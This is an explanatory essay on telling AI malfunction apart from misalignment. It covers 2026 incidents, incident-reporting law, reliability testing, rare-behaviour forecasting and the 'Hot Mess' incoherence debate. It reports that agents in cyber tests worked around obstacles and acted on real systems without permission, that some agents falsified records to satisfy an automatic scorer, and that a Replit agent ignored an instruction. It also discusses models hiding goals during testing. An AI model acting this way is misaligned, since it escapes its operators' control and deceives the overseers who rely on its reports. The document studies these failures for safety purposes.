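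Anthropic itself points out most of the limits of the evidence for misalignment. When it examined the models' internal activity, it found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. It also simulated a similar situation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, so the classification may change again.

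### What the tests show in each case

| Case | Does it recur? | Does a repair stop it? | Does the system work around obstacles? | Does its reasoning state an aim? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's three bugs | Irregularly | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of one | Pure malfunction |
| Replit's agent | Not known | Separating the databases removes only the opportunity | It ignored an instruction | Only an explanation afterwards | Undecided |
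| OpenAI's agents | Yes, in a later test | No, they found new routes | Yes | Yes, to satisfy the scorer | Misalignment, helped by faults in the test |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, in a simulated version | Only unambiguous evidence stopped it | Yes | Yes, to complete the exercise, which it called a simulation | Probably misalignment |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, in four runs | Signs that it lacked permission often did | Yes | Yes, to complete the exercise | Mainly a mistake about permission, made recklessly |

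Whether a model worked around obstacles and stated an aim distinguishes Claude's bugs from the three cyber cases, but it doesn't distinguish Mythos 5 from Opus 4.7. To tell those two apart, Anthropic had to correct the suspected false belief and see whether the behaviour changed. Both models were in faulty environments made by the same company, so classifying all the incidents by that shared fault would be a mistake.

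Pan and colleagues classify failures at four levels, and a single incident can involve more than one. The levels are technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and governance. They place the 2026 cyber tests at all four, because an agent found a way out, continued when it should have stopped, affected real systems without permission, and was weakly overseen. Engineers can use the scheme to decide where to add safeguards without having to determine the agent's goals. But it counts an unauthorised action as a failure of conduct whether the agent misunderstood its permission or disregarded it, and those two problems need different remedies.

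Investigators would need unusual access to do better. In late July METR proposed that independent researchers be allowed to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also suggested training models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would apply a repair test to training, and it could show where a tendency came from, which none of the four tests does when applied only to the finished model. Investigators would have many cases to study, since METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

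### How reporting rules classify failures

Laws and official definitions mostly avoid the problem by classifying incidents according to the harm done. The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't define "malfunctioning", but because the definition also covers an "incident", misaligned behaviour that causes such harm would qualify whether or not it counts as a malfunction. Claude's bugs, though clearly malfunctions, would not qualify unless a bad answer had led to one of the listed harms.

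The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition provides a shared vocabulary but doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents.

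People may use the word "malfunction" loosely. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, attributes the incidents to the models' malfunction, "due to misconfiguration of test environments". An AI system generated this label, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The label dates from 1 September, eight days before Anthropic withdrew its first reading of the incidents. Even on that reading, the defect was in the environment, not the models.

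California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, doesn't use malfunction as a category at all. It lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
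- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

A pure malfunction could fall under the second or third kind if it did enough harm. The fourth kind depends on how the system behaved, and the Hugging Face case shows how hard it could be to apply. The agents falsified parts of their records in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure something else. But they were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

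None of the three definitions requires anyone to identify the cause of the failure. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they have established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, and must then investigate. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice go further and commit to providing a root cause analysis, to the best of their knowledge, but they don't have to say whether the model was misaligned. A report under SB 53 covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

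Reporting deadlines can also fall before a mistaken first classification is corrected. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and the AI Act sets the same general limit for high-risk systems, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and withdrew its original classification 47 days later. A report filed on the fifteenth day would have described an operational failure. The AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a full one later, which suits such cases better if someone keeps investigating after the first report.

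## Whether unknown malfunctions can be anticipated

Incident reports come after a failure, and Stix and colleagues doubt that people can learn how to avoid a malfunction before it happens. Whether they are right depends on what people don't know about the malfunction.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Consider again the hospital whose AI system sometimes invents a drug dose. Its staff could be ignorant in three ways:

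| What the staff don't know | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| When a known failure will happen | They know that one answer in 100,000 contains an invented dose, but not which one | Check every dose |
| How often it happens | They know that the system invents doses, but have never counted | Count the errors in a sample |
| That this kind of failure exists | Nobody has noticed that the system confuses patients who share a name | Search for new kinds, estimate how much remains unseen, or limit the damage any failure can do |

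Only the last row is about unknown unknowns. The reliability problems that Stix and colleagues include mostly belong in the other two.

A failure can also move from one row to another. Glitch tokens were in the last row until Rumbelow and Watkins discovered them by experimenting with the models, where the worst result was an insulting reply. Once they had tested the whole vocabulary, the main uncertainty left was when a user would type one. So a failure may have to occur before anyone can describe it, but that can happen in a test.

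People can also recognise a failure without knowing the fault behind it, so unknown faults matter most when they produce failures that nobody would recognise. The "previously unknown quantity" in Apollo's definition is a cause. A pharmacist using the reference table will catch a wrong dose whether it came from an untrained token, a compiler bug or an outdated document. Confusing two patients is more dangerous, because the dose may be normal for the wrong person, and the table won't reveal the mistake.

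### Why tests can't cover every case

Engineers testing an ordinary program can go through its written requirements and ask how it might violate each one. Nobody has written such requirements for recognising a pedestrian or giving good advice. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure first among the challenges for AI reliability. They also point out that engineers could read the rules of older expert systems, but a modern language model has no such rules to inspect.

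The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. GPT-3's 50,257 tokens are few enough to test one by one, but they form about 2.5 billion pairs and 127 trillion triples. At a million tests a day, the pairs would take seven years and the triples almost 350,000 years. Real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

Testing one input may also reveal little about similar inputs. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it holds nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that software lacks this continuity because specific combinations of events cause its failures, rather than too much of some identifiable stress. They were writing about conventional programs, but the same applies to a model that understands the glitch token "fortawesome" only when it contains a space.

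Finally, the system and its surroundings change. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Some AI systems also modify themselves based on experience. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system keeps as a new version that needs engineers' approval.

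Together these difficulties rule out a complete test, but a random sample of real situations is enough to measure how often a system fails.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes n tests that its developers have drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

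p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A system that then handles a million requests a day could fail 300 times a day and still be consistent with the test results.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the limit reflects how surprising the clean record would be if the rate were higher. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit. Working out that chance also requires a judgement, made before the test, about how likely different rates are.

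The calculation covers every kind of failure that the testers would recognise if they saw it, including kinds they have never thought of. The testers can therefore put a limit on the overall failure rate without naming the possible failures.

The limit is far too high to be useful against disasters. Developers would need 3,000 years of operation without a loss of control to show in this way that a system's chance of causing one is below 0.1 per cent per year. They could instead run a thousand copies for three years, but the copies would have to work under conditions in which a loss of control could happen, which would be too dangerous outside a simulation.

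### The limits of proof for very reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Some critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

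In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing it would take to show that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

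Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. They ask what an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program should believe after it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

R(t) = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If t equals t<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore justify even odds that the program will run for another thousand without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would first require a billion hours without failure. The observer can avoid this only by being confident in the program before the test. In one of their examples, engineers who need even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand would essentially have to believe from the start that the program could run for a million.

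Such confidence might come from the developers' record. But if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for someone with no earlier opinion. After ten successes, that chance is about 92 per cent, far too low for this purpose.

Engineers can also extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they repair it, but reaching the required reliability this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which repairing six bugs reduced one program's failure rate to 0.08 per cent per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, leaving those that rarely cause failures.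 Littlewood and Strigini mention data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Software testing data give some indication of how fast the yearly risk h<sub>t</sub> might fall. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The failure rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the testing time, so it fell much more slowly than in the case where the risk halves every year. This is only one program, and its failures were not catastrophes, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they have consistently seen diminishing returns.

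Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, and for a very reliable system that takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

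Copies of an AI model are cheap compared with flight computers, and a million of them would accumulate ten billion hours in 14 months. Butler and Finelli also found that the amount of testing required depends heavily on how often a system has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. An AI system that makes one important decision a day could therefore be much easier to verify than one that steers an aircraft, although slow decisions usually also take longer to test.

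Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their result after about 20 years. They thought that the basic message still held, but that faster computers had moved the limit. Once engineers can simulate very long tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the results is right. This doubt is especially serious for AI. If the judging program doesn't detect that the system has confused two patients, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

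Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed number. In their view, being unable to prove a demanding figure is no reason for engineers to stop stating the risk in numbers. If people have little reason to be confident in a system, they should know this before they deploy it.

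### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of past failures can help to estimate how many future failures will be of a new kind. Suppose the hospital has logged 200 failures and sorted them by kind, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about

f<sub>1</sub>/n = 30/200 = 15 per cent

where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once and n is the number of failures. To see why, imagine removing one failure from the log and asking whether the other 199 include another of the same kind. For 30 of the 200 the answer is no, so each of these would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest. Alan Turing developed the method while he was breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

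The 15 per cent is a share of failures, not of all answers. If the 200 failures came from a million answers, the hospital can expect about 30 of the next million answers to fail in a way it hasn't seen.

With only 200 failures the estimate is very rough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares a newer method with an upper limit based on Good–Turing, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

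f<sub>1</sub>/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For the hospital and δ = 0.05, the second term is 36 percentage points, so up to 51 per cent of the next failures could be of new kinds. With 20,000 failures, the term would be less than 4 points. The formula assumes the testers decided in advance when to look. If they check repeatedly and stop when the result seems good enough, they need a wider margin. With a standard correction for ten checks, the hospital's upper limit rises to 59 per cent.

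Software testers can use the same idea even before they have found any failure. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares testing to an ecologist's search for new species. A program called a fuzzer generates random inputs, and the tester sorts them into "species" by what they make the software do. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will belong to a new species, which *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls the discovery probability. An input that exposed an undiscovered error would also count as a new species, so if no error has appeared yet, the chance that the next input will expose one can't be greater than the discovery probability.

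The estimate depends on how people sort the failures. If the hospital decides that its 30 unique failures are variants of kinds it has seen many times, the estimate drops to zero. If it describes every failure in such detail that no two are alike, the estimate rises to 100 per cent. Neither decision changes what the system will do next, so the 15 per cent estimate is useful only if the categories suit the hospital's purpose, for instance if a single safeguard would stop every failure in a category.

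The estimate also doesn't show whether a new kind of failure would be harmless, such as a spelling mistake, or fatal, such as a lethal dosing error. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results of this type concern the total probability of all unseen events, not the probability of each one.

The method's main assumption is that the next failures will come from the same source as the logged ones. That stops being true when the hospital opens a children's ward, an update changes the model, or attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. Even good repairs affect the estimate. If engineers fixed every kind of failure in the log, failures would fall by about 85 per cent, but all the remaining ones would be of new kinds.

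People can sometimes argue that old evidence still counts after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive on the same roads in spring and summer. The paper's method carries over some of the confidence gained from the earlier driving, but an assessor first has to state how confident they are that the new season is at least as safe as the old one. They can't get that judgement from the earlier driving, because none of it took place in spring or summer.

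### Forecasting rare behaviour

A language model may behave well through thousands of tests and still do something dangerous once people have sent it a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such behaviour from a small test in which it never appears. The method works because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but researchers can measure its 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer.

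The method has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a particular dangerous chemical.
2. They collect between 100 and 1,000 requests and measure each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. They can read the probability of a specific answer from the model's own calculations, or have the model answer many times and count.
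3. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. On a graph of these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the share that matters in use. For 100,000 requests, they read off the score that one request in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

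Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01 per cent, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1 per cent. The factor is then 0.75, so the worst in 10,000 should have about 0.6 per cent and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect a straight line for the extremes of many distributions, but not all.

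Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings. They underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, instead of the ten worst, did so 72 per cent of the time.

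Counting a forecast as a success if it was within a factor of ten is generous. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts did well on a more ordinary task, in which the researchers varied a model's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted and actual probabilities differed by only 0.05 on average, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in practice.

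The method estimates how often a failure happens, but it can't find unknown unknowns, because researchers must specify a behaviour before they can measure its probability. The description can be broad, though. If the behaviour is "fails to repeat the string it was given", the forecast also covers tokens that nobody has tried and causes that nobody understands. Researchers could use an even broader description, such as "any answer that a judge considers harmful", but they would then miss harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise.

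### What later forecasts add

Several papers from 2026 refine such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* aims to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events precisely, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often ordinary prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. Both still require someone to choose the behaviour first.

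*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for requests that the forecasters had not seen. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with a random 30 per cent of the paraphrases for making the forecasts and the rest for checking them. Nearly every request used for checking would therefore have had a paraphrase among those used for forecasting. The result supports forecasts about more requests of a familiar kind, but it doesn't test whether forecasts hold for new kinds.

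In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They explain that the forecast extends a line through the worst cases in the test. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that the model handles terribly, a test with 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of them, and the line will describe only the ordinary prompts. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can succeed, however the line is drawn.

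Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small part and a large part, forecast the worst results in the large part from the small one, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. An adjustment counts only if it also lowers the risk, since a model could otherwise become predictable by failing all the time. The method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps.

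This idea is promising because it makes predictability something developers can aim for. But it probably works best if the large set contains examples of the rare kinds, and developers still have to define what counts as a failure. A rare kind that is missing from both the training tasks and the test could still come as a surprise.

### How the car industry searches for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, treats the search for unknown failures as a task that continues throughout a system's life. It divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

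| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the situation** | A pedestrian crosses in clear daylight | A pedestrian crosses while a low sun shines into the camera |
| **Engineers don't know the situation** | An odd reflection that the car ignores | An odd reflection that makes the car brake hard on a motorway |

Engineers aim to shrink both areas on the right until the remaining risk is acceptable. They first describe what the function should do and where it should work. They then look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that could trigger them, such as the low sun. When they find a dangerous situation, they can improve the sensor or the software, or restrict the function so that it doesn't operate there. They then test the situation again.

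To find dangerous situations that aren't already on their list, engineers drive long distances on public roads, vary conditions at random in simulation and study reports from cars already in use. Each situation they discover moves from the unknown area to the known one, where they can deal with it. If discoveries become rarer while the testing stays equally varied, that is some evidence that the unknown area is shrinking, for the same reason as in the Good–Turing estimate.

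The standard requires the manufacturer to set a target for the remaining risk, for example by comparison with human drivers, and to argue that the car meets it. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the unknown dangerous area is empty. Under the 3/n rule, if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a car would need to drive 300 million miles without one to demonstrate a rate at least as low. Because this is so much driving, manufacturers also rely on simulation and on less serious events, such as near misses, which happen often enough to measure.

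The approach transfers well to an AI system with a narrow task, such as reading one type of X-ray. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because engineers can't easily describe everything the assistant should do or everywhere people will use it. A company can reduce the problem by limiting the assistant to certain tasks, as a car maker might limit a function to motorways in good weather, but the assistant then loses some of the generality that the company was selling.

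### Limiting harm without naming the failure

People can limit the damage a system could do without knowing how it will fail, as long as they know what they want to protect. For example, if the nightly agent that deletes temporary files has permission to delete files in only one folder, it can't delete the customer database, whether the path is corrupted, the agent misreads an instruction, or something happens that nobody has thought of.

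Stix and colleagues recommend limits of this type on a system's *deployment context* (the task and surroundings in which people use it), its *affordances* (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world), and its *permissions* (what it may do with those affordances). For each affordance, they suggest asking whether the task requires it and what actions it could enable. Listing every possible action is also a large task, but it is often easier than listing every possible cause of a wrong one. Pan and colleagues similarly advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted computer account.

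Such limits are weakest where the useful action and the harmful action are the same. An agent that balances a power grid must be able to disconnect a district, so permissions alone can't prevent it from disconnecting one for no reason.

Companies can also begin with a small deployment and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. According to Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for somebody who starts out knowing nothing about the system, there is a 50 per cent chance of a failure before the total operating time has doubled, and a 90 per cent chance before it has grown tenfold. Starting small therefore makes it likely that the failure will come while few copies are running and engineers can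 still repair the cause cheaply. This doesn't help if a single copy can cause a disaster, or if the problem arises only when thousands of copies interact.

A third possibility is to put the most important protection into a part simple enough to test thoroughly. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design life-critical systems so that their reliability can later be proved, by using few interacting parts and making their failures easy to model. Suppose the hospital's AI system sends doses directly to a pump. A mechanical limiter that never lets more than a safe amount through would protect patients from every overdose, though not from receiving too little. Engineers could test the limiter without understanding the AI system.

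## Whether more capable systems malfunction less

Newer AI models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but they may still need safeguards such as dose limiters and narrow permissions. The danger from malfunction also depends on which mistakes remain, how much people use the systems, and how long the systems work without anyone checking them.

### The "hot mess" prediction

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict that very capable AI systems working on complex tasks will usually fail inconsistently, in ways that serve no stable goal. Their blog post about the paper compares such failures to industrial accidents, such as a nuclear plant melting down because the AI that meant to run it got distracted by French poetry. If this prediction is right, failures like those Apollo calls pure malfunctions will become more important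 relative to misalignment as AI improves.

The idea goes back to a small survey published in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the 2026 paper. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and organisations by intelligence. Six others ranked the same 60 by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, whereas the 2026 paper tries to measure models' actual mistakes.

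### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose someone asks a model the same question many times. The *bias* of its answers is the distance between their average and the correct answer. The *variance* is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Together they make up the model's error:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

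error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly, but Hägele and colleagues ask one trained model the same question many times.

The calculation is easiest for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the correct value is always 1. If the model fails a question with probability q, its average score is 1 − q. Bias² is then q² and variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q. Two models that fail equally often can get very different results:

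| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always fails the same 20% of questions and passes the rest | Fails every question 20% of the time |
| Average bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

In this version, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a failed attempt, the model would succeed if it tried the same question again. That chance is zero for model A and 80 per cent for model B.

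Hägele and colleagues want error-incoherence to show what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many, but it does this only partly. For a model like B, which fails every question equally often, error-incoherence is 1 − q, so it rises as the model improves. It is 0.5 if the model fails half the time and 0.9 if it fails a tenth of the time. A rise in error-incoherence may therefore mean only that the model fails less often.

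### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They used graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to almost every question. For the programming tasks, they applied the squared error above to each of the small programs that check a solution. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related measure based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, and found that squared error gave similar results.

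The most consistent finding by Hägele and colleagues was that more of the error came from variance on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers were clearly more inconsistent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

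This controls for differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. The model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is uncertain. A long argument may also make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one. Another experiment suggests that length alone isn't the cause. When the models were given larger budgets for reasoning, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning were itself the problem, error-incoherence should have risen. But the companies don't publish how these budgets work, so we can't be sure the comparison isolates the effect of length.

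Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on error-incoherence was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

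The definition explains much of this. A small model may get a hard question wrong every time, which counts entirely as bias. If a larger model gets it right half the time, error-incoherence on that question rises from 0 to 0.5 while the number of failures halves. On easy questions, a large model may answer nearly everything correctly, and its few remaining mistakes may be consistent ones, which are mostly bias. Some of these may be errors in the answer key instead. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no errors, but if a key is wrong, a perfect model will be marked wrong on that question every time.

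They also built an artificial test of whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it well. They trained small language models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)<sup>T</sup>A(x − b)

Here x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and A makes the bowl curve about 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. After training, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each. Bias was the distance between the average end point and b, and variance was how widely the end points scattered. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many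 steps.

But "variance" in this experiment measures scatter between starting points, not between repeated attempts. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same starting point should lead to the same path every time. A repeatable fault that sent the model too far left from some points and too far right from others would therefore count as variance.

Finally, Hägele and colleagues tested averaging the answers from several attempts as a remedy. Averaging E attempts reduces the variance to 1/E of its former value and leaves the bias unchanged. They confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, which they combined in groups of up to 32. For model B in the table, averaging 16 attempts would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. As they point out, averaging is often impossible for an agent that acts in the world,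 for example by deleting a file.

### Objections and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the paper measures. For example, a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would have an error-incoherence of almost 1. Yet it would hardly ever make a mistake, and this figure doesn't imply that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal competently. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

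RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a lack of the right inclination. The smallest models in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different target. A fall in bias as models grow shows that they have become more capable, but it is little evidence of whether a much more capable system would have the wrong goal. A system that hid its goal could also answer test questions as its developers wished and make only occasional random errors, so it would appear incoherent but friendly during testing.

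Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. A language model is a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step according to rules, and only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems pursue a fixed goal. The post's answer is that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those anyway because it doesn't pick systems at random. Companies are also working hard to train models that can pursue a task for a long time.

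In a reply, the paper's team accepted several of these points. They conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They proposed a more exact name for what the study measured, "cross-sample error-consistency", and acknowledged other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The current paper and blog post use the narrower term "error-incoherence", and the post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence".

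In a comment on the post, David Johnston defended the study's relevance. Some researchers expect AI systems to acquire general skill sooner than they acquire the right goals. Such a system should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin, because it is skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is evidence against this expectation, though Johnston would call it extremely weak. RobertM replied that either pattern is compatible with a system that conceals its goals.

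Johnston seems right about the direction of the evidence, but most of the tests were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. A model with a hidden goal of gaining power would have no obvious reason to get a chemistry question wrong. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and would score high on variance as a result.

### Why inconsistency isn't the same as malfunction

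Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, but pure malfunctions can produce either. The agent with the corrupted file path has no wrong goal, but it deletes the customer database every night, so its error-incoherence is 0. Many ordinary software bugs are just as repeatable. GPT-3 gave varying answers to many of the odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found, but it also repeated some of its wrong answers, so one type of defect can produce both bias and variance.

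Misalignment can also appear as variance. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions. If that rate had been the same for every question, its error-incoherence would have been 0.8. An agent that deleted complaints about its work in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99, even if the deletion was deliberate.

So an investigator can't use the measure to determine whether a system had a wrong goal. It is more useful for choosing a safeguard. If failures are inconsistent, people can ask the system several times and compare the answers. That doesn't help with a failure that happens every time, but such a failure is easier to find in testing because a single attempt with the right input reveals it.

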